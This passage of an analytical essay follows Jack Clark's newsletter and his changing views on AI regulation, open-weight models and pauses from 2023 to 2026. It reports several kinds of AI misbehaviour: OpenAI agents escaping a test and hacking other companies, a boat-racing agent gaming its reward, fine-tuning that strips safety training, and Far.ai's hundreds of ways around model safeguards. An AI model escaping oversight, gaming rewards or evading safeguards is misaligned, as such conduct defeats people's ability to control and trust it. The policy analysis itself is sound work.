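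They also built a chatbot, Guanaco, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on about 9,000 examples. Fine-tuning the largest version took 24 hours on a single chip. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, Guanaco got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. Clark also reported ratings based on human judgments, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Guanaco scored 1,023, ChatGPT 916 and GPT-4 1,176. By those ratings, Guanaco would beat GPT-4 about 30% of the time.

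These results are less reliable than they look. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to whichever answer came first, and rated its own answers much more highly than people did. Human raters ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last. On a larger set of 953 questions, ChatGPT did slightly better than the biggest Guanaco. Still, a small university team had taken a model that Meta had paid to train and, in a day, turned it into a chatbot roughly comparable to a leading commercial one.

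Clark called this a big deal for AI governance. He wrote that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, and that the main barrier had been the amount of hardware it took. With QLoRA, he wrote, it had become "really, really difficult" to stop people from altering a model as they pleased on readily available machines. Dettmers and colleagues had not tested whether QLoRA could remove safety training. They turned raw language models into chatbots, and fine-tuning reduced social bias, the one safety measure they reported. QLoRA also requires a model's weights, so it would not help someone who can reach the model only through its developer's website.

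Clark was right about open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot monitor those users, ban them or withdraw the model.

### The demand for open models

A government could avoid much of this problem if companies did not release their weights, but in issue 330 Clark described two businesses doing the opposite. SambaNova, an AI training company, had made BLOOMChat, a 176-billion-parameter chatbot based on the open model BLOOM. In SambaNova's own study across six languages, people preferred BLOOMChat's answers to GPT-4's 45% of the time. Together, a startup that had helped with BLOOMChat, had raised $20 million to build open models and train them on computers in many places.

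Clark was most interested in the politics of that investment, which went against the centralised development that many AI companies advocated. Open models had once depended heavily on nonprofit research groups, but now investors were paying for them too. He thought "the world as a collective" was bringing these models into existence regardless of what others wanted. A regulator would face companies with customers, money and a principled case for openness.

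In the QLoRA paper, Dettmers and colleagues accepted that people could use fine-tuning to cause harm, but argued that wide access to language models would allow better independent analysis than leaving them to large corporations that don't release models or code for auditing. Clark ended his item on the paper with this argument and did not answer it.

The argument is reasonable, and AISI partly agrees, since some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to weights. Openness can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics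 in a week and a hospital cannot. Developers also cannot recall copies of published weights if independent scrutiny finds a serious danger.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Clark wrote that open models were racing to catch up with closed ones. They have stayed close behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's tests measure the gap by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now:

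| Published | Measured by | Abilities compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, recent open models | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

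The figures show no steady trend, and the cyber results come from different tests. The real gap may also be wider than the scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

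During a lag of several months, controls on closed models can keep a new hacking ability out of most people's hands while companies repair their systems, provided the companies know about it and act quickly. But the open models that AISI tested came from China, where an American licensing agency would have no authority over their developers.

Safeguards on these models are weak even before anyone alters them. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking part. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still repair the safeguards.

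Attackers are using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models, so open models are only part of the explanation. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but with greater speed and persistence, according to the agency's post, which Whitehouse (2026) quotes in *CTO at NCSC Summary*.

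In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that in its tests GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Good security practice helps less against such attacks, because users cannot install an update they have not received.

### Competition between companies and states

Issue 330 also covered PaLM 2, Google's new language model. Clark noted that Google disclosed little about the training data or computing power in its technical report, much like OpenAI in its report on GPT-4. He compared this to a repeated game in which each player withholds information and so encourages the others to do the same. He also saw it as normal for a maturing industry, since few manufacturers publish all the science behind their products.

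This makes enforcement harder, because a regulator cannot apply a threshold based on computing power without knowing how much a company used. Outsiders often still have to guess the amount. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include estimates of training compute for several Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Secrecy may not be the only reason for the missing estimates, since some of the newest open models lack them too. A law could require companies to tell a regulator in confidence what they keep from competitors.

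Governments have a stronger reason to resist limits when they want the technology for themselves. The same issue opened with Palantir, which was adding language models to the data systems it supplies to armies and intelligence agencies. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, suggested that a commander might ask a model which special forces units were closest to enemy tanks and had enough Javelin missiles to attack, and the model would answer from the military's own databases. Clark thought that amid the talk of pauses, people should remember that states are unlikely to slow down when they could win or lose a war.

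Military use has grown greatly since then. In *Integrated AI*, the commentator Thompson (2026) traces this growth largely through press reports and Palantir's material. The 2023 demonstration of Palantir's platform listed small open models, one with 12 billion parameters. By late 2025 its users could choose GPT-5. Maven, the Pentagon system that Palantir runs, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and NATO had bought a version. In March 2026 Thompson wrote that the platform had been used to strike 6,000 targets in Iran within a few weeks, though that number does not show how much a language model contributed to any one strike.

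This supports Clark's prediction about military demand, but it is a weaker argument against licensing, since a government could regulate commercial products and exempt its own forces. The general pause that the March 2023 letter asked for, however, would have delayed military systems too, because armies now use the same general-purpose models as everyone else.

Clark's company, Anthropic, has since faced the problem he described. Its AI model, Claude, became available on Palantir's platform in November 2024. Thompson writes that Anthropic later refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk".

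## The extinction statement and Clark's own position

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was also worried about control. In issue 328, on 8 May, Clark reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could talk about the risks of advanced AI without causing problems for his employer. Hinton had told the New York Times that companies should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it".

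Clark listed some earlier warnings. Dan Hendrycks, a young researcher, had argued in a paper that smart machines would probably evolve to out-compete humans and would not be especially kind to them. Bengio had said that AI development was becoming scary and hard to control. Before either of them, Meg Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, had written about the dangers of ever larger models. Clark wrote that "the banging is coming from inside the proverbial house" now that Hinton had spoken out too.

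Mitchell and Gebru had written largely about harms from existing models, while Hendrycks worried about later systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* explains his argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest spread more than the rest. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many variants and develop the successful ones further. Competition would then favour systems that replace human workers, and systems that protect themselves would have an advantage. One weakness is that people do the selecting and could select for obedience, so Hendrycks has to assume that competition leaves them little choice.

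Hinton, Bengio and Hendrycks signed the Statement on AI Risk three weeks later, and Hendrycks ran the organisation that released it. Neither Mitchell nor Gebru is among the hundreds of names listed on the statement's page.

### The statement and its signatories

The signatories' full statement was 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

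The Center for AI Safety wrote that its *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make it easier to raise the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her. A public list of signatories shows her that many of them worry too, and that everyone else can see it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

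Hendrycks kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could still sign it. He said a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

The March pause letter had taken a different approach:

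| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Request | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Early signatories | More than 1,000, few of them from the leading AI companies | More than 350, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

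Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement had even less nuance, but as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, it did not ask for a pause. Altman could sign it without changing his company's plans. Some people supported both documents, including Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, who is on the Center for AI Safety's list.

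Signatories from outside the industry included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had both signed the pause letter, were missing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders were missing too. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by the day of release. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face.

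### Why Clark did not sign

Clark's name is missing too, although six other co-founders of Anthropic signed, including Amodei. Clark explained why on 12 June in *Import AI 332*, the first issue after the statement. He wrote that his senior colleagues' signatures already made the company's view clear, and that he had "something of an aversion to signing onto stuff" and preferred to write about it in the newsletter.

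Neither reason is a disagreement with the statement. Clark told readers that they should be concerned if all these people were. This is an appeal to authority that the list only partly supports. Many well-informed people took the danger seriously enough to sign, but the signatories gave no reasons and no estimate of how likely extinction was.

He gave more space in that issue to Apollo Research, a new organisation that planned to build tests for deception in AI systems. He wrote that governments had a "chicken&egg problem". They needed to be able to require safety tests for advanced systems, but few such tests existed, so it was hard to write particular ones into policy. He hoped groups like Apollo would solve this by building the tests first.

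### Criticisms of the statement

Some people dismissed the statement as marketing. Meyer thought its lack of detail had helped attract Altman and Anthropic's leaders, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without proposing any measure that might limit them later. Clark conceded that the statement might be marketing, but found this hard to reconcile with the likely result, which was more government attention and therefore more friction for AI developers. He could not imagine the heads of oil or tobacco companies, at a similar stage of their industries, calling for action on climate change or cancer.

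The comparison shows how unusual the statement was, but it provides little evidence about motive. Calling an AI model powerful enough to be dangerous may well impress customers and investors, whereas calling cigarettes deadly does not help to sell them. Regulation also costs some companies more than others, as the critics of licensing had pointed out after the Senate hearing.

Hendrycks responded to the complaint about missing policy by saying he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". That is reasonable for a first step, but a signature turned out to be a poor guide to what someone would support. Altman was asking for licences when he signed, and two years later he had dropped the idea.

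A more serious criticism was that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist who had written about large language models with Gebru and Mitchell, wanted people to worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing in AI's name, rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. Schneier's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* quotes a fuller argument by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, more urgent dangers deserved more weight, including growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom.

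Hendrycks replied in the press release that the world had to deal with both kinds of risk, and that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The Center for AI Safety added that some remedies would address both. It endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems do, from copyright infringement to help with a chemical weapon. Another would ensure that people could override an AI system's decision.

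This answers the charge that extinction risk is a distraction from present harms only where the same remedies address both, and often they do not. Liability is a poor defence against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt a company before it had paid its victims. Testing whether a model can replicate itself does not help someone whose loan application a biased system has rejected. Governments therefore have to choose how much time and money to spend on each kind of harm.

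Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the statement, wrote on 1 June that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same group as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and concluded, much like Clark, that he should stop signing group statements.

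The organisers are hardly to blame for a signatory misreading the most prominent word in a 22-word text. But Schneier's post makes the long list of names harder to interpret, since there is no way to know how many others signed because of the comparison.

### Government reactions

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this". He also said he had stressed the importance of guardrails to AI companies.

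The Center for AI Safety saw a change of tone in the United States. The White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, but a new federal research plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". However, the White House published that plan a week before the statement, so the plan cannot have been a response to it and instead shows that opinion was already moving.

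### What Clark said elsewhere in 2023

In public that year, Clark talked less about extinction than about who controlled AI and whether anyone could test it. His view of the pause letter is known only second-hand, from Schaeffer's talk notes in *AI Awakening*. According to the notes, Clark said that Anthropic had not signed because it thought such letters were ineffective, and that the underlying problem was a lack of trust among companies and between companies and the public. He favoured a national research cloud (publicly funded computing power for researchers) and found it "hard to see a world with joint stops".

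The notes are brief and not entirely reliable. In them, Clark also says that the letter's signatories came from a small number of organisations such as Google and OpenAI, whereas Roose reported that few came from the leading companies. But when asked what was "unsafe" about AI, Clark reportedly answered that a small set of private actors were making private decisions about how to use it, which fits everything else he said that year.

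He made the same point on the American public radio network NPR on 10 May, six days after the White House meeting. In the transcript, New England Public Media's *Artificial intelligence can be found in many places* (2023), he said that AI systems were improving "far more quickly than our ability to evaluate them" and that government, universities and civil society should be more involved. His main concern was that models could do things their makers did not know about. He compared this to a car company putting a car on sale and then learning that it could fly.

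When the interviewer asked what might help, Clark pointed to the red teaming planned for DEF CON and suggested that policymakers might one day want this done before every release. That is a milder requirement than Altman's licence, because a developer could be required to have its model tested this way without needing permission to release it.

Clark gave his fullest statement on 18 July, when he addressed the UN Security Council. "We cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors," he said, according to the text in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023). He asked the council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that was getting cheaper and more capable, and that companies could sell at the speed of a computer. He argued that whoever sells such labour gains political influence. He also argued that AI systems should go through rigorous tests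 because people who do critical jobs do.

He then argued that without good tests, governments depend on what companies tell them, and the likely results include regulatory capture. Sensible regulation, he said, would therefore start with the ability to measure a model's capabilities and flaws. In a note published with the speech, Clark went further than many people who work on AI safety. He wrote that even if someone fully solved the safety problem, a concentration of power over AI could make society so unstable that the solution might not matter much.

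The speech did not mention licences or extinction. It also left unresolved how a government could test AI systems without depending on the companies it was trying to oversee. In 2023 those companies employed many of the people who knew how to build the tests, which is one reason Britain's decision to build its own testing body mattered.

### The GPT-2 essay of June 2024

A year later Clark publicly opposed licensing. In *Import AI 375*, published on 3 June 2024, Clark (2024) looked back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when he worked there. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. By the time of the essay, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, anyone could train a similar model for about $20.

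Clark concluded that people like him had often foreseen real risks but had a poor record of judging their timing, scale and severity. He therefore thought their forecasts were a weak basis for strict rules now. He also thought such rules would be hard to undo. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote in a passage reproduced in *GPT2 five years on*. Governments rarely give powers back, he argued, so the powers they receive today are the least they will have in future.

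For this reason he was "increasingly at odds" with proposals for licences to develop AI, rules that made it harder to release large open models, a worldwide halt to development, and new agencies to enforce compliance. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because he thought it had discouraged the building of reactors. Senator Graham had used nuclear licensing as a model. Clark also warned that unpopular proposals would create organised opposition. He still thought governments should measure what AI systems can do and track their effects on society.

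The essay changed Clark's position, but it was not the reversal suggested by Willison's description of him as an early proponent of regulating the training of large models. Clark had not endorsed licences in the May 2023 issues, although the extreme-risks paper he co-wrote had allowed for something similar.

His argument has two weaknesses. Governments do sometimes give up powers, as when the Trump administration set about removing Biden's AI policies. Failing to regulate can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, whereas a government can repeal a licensing law, even if slowly. The difficulty of taking powers back is a good reason to be careful about which ones to grant, but whether to wait also depends on how much harm might be done in the meantime.

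### Clark's fear in October 2025

By October 2025 Clark sounded much more alarmed. That month's *Import AI 431* reprinted "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). In it he recalled seeing frightening shapes in the dark as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

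One of Clark's reasons was that Anthropic's latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed many more signs of situational awareness and at times behaved as if it knew it was an AI system. He said his argument did not depend on whether the model was conscious, because the behaviour was a symptom of something its makers could neither fully explain nor predict.

An older example came from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI and trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat kept circling to hit the same targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because this earned a higher score. Clark saw no real difference between this and a language model trained on an imperfect measure of helpfulness.

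The boat example shows that a system can pursue the reward and miss the purpose without any awareness. Clark's third reason was more speculative. AI systems had begun to write parts of the code used to build their successors, and he said they would "surely eventually" start to think about how they wanted to be designed. A few lines later he said only that he could not rule out their wanting this, which is much easier to defend.

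His proposals had changed less than his tone. He wanted AI companies to spend more time listening to the public, including labour groups and religious leaders, and urged people to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He expected a crisis that would give politicians the chance to do something more ambitious, and wanted transparency rules in place before it came.

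### A brake for AI development

In June 2026 Clark went further, saying in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026) that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake, and that Anthropic wanted to help build one so that the world could choose to pause AI research while society adjusted. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

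Clark also overcame his aversion to signing things. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Clark and Amodei both signed (Willison, 2026), and by the next day more than 1,200 people had done so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

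In *Import AI 467*, Clark called this a "giant collective action problem". Every company might be better off if all of them slowed down, but one that slowed down alone would fall behind. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had shared a different analogy from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Even a selfish person should move carefully there, because running could drown the runner too. Which analogy fits depends on how likely a company thinks its own model is to cause the disaster. The more likely that seems, the less the company needs others to agree to slow down before it does so itself.

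Clark added that some levels of machine intelligence might be too dangerous to reach for now. This was a large shift from his earlier doubt that joint stops were possible and his opposition to a worldwide halt in 2024. The positions are not strictly contradictory, because creating the power to stop AI research does not commit anyone to using it. But by his own argument, a government might never give that power back.

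Some of the company leaders who signed in 2023 have since asked for more specific measures. Willison also noted that Ilya Sutskever signed "Pacing the Frontier". Sutskever had signed the extinction statement as OpenAI's chief scientist and now works at Safe Superintelligence. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November he followed with his plan for legislation.
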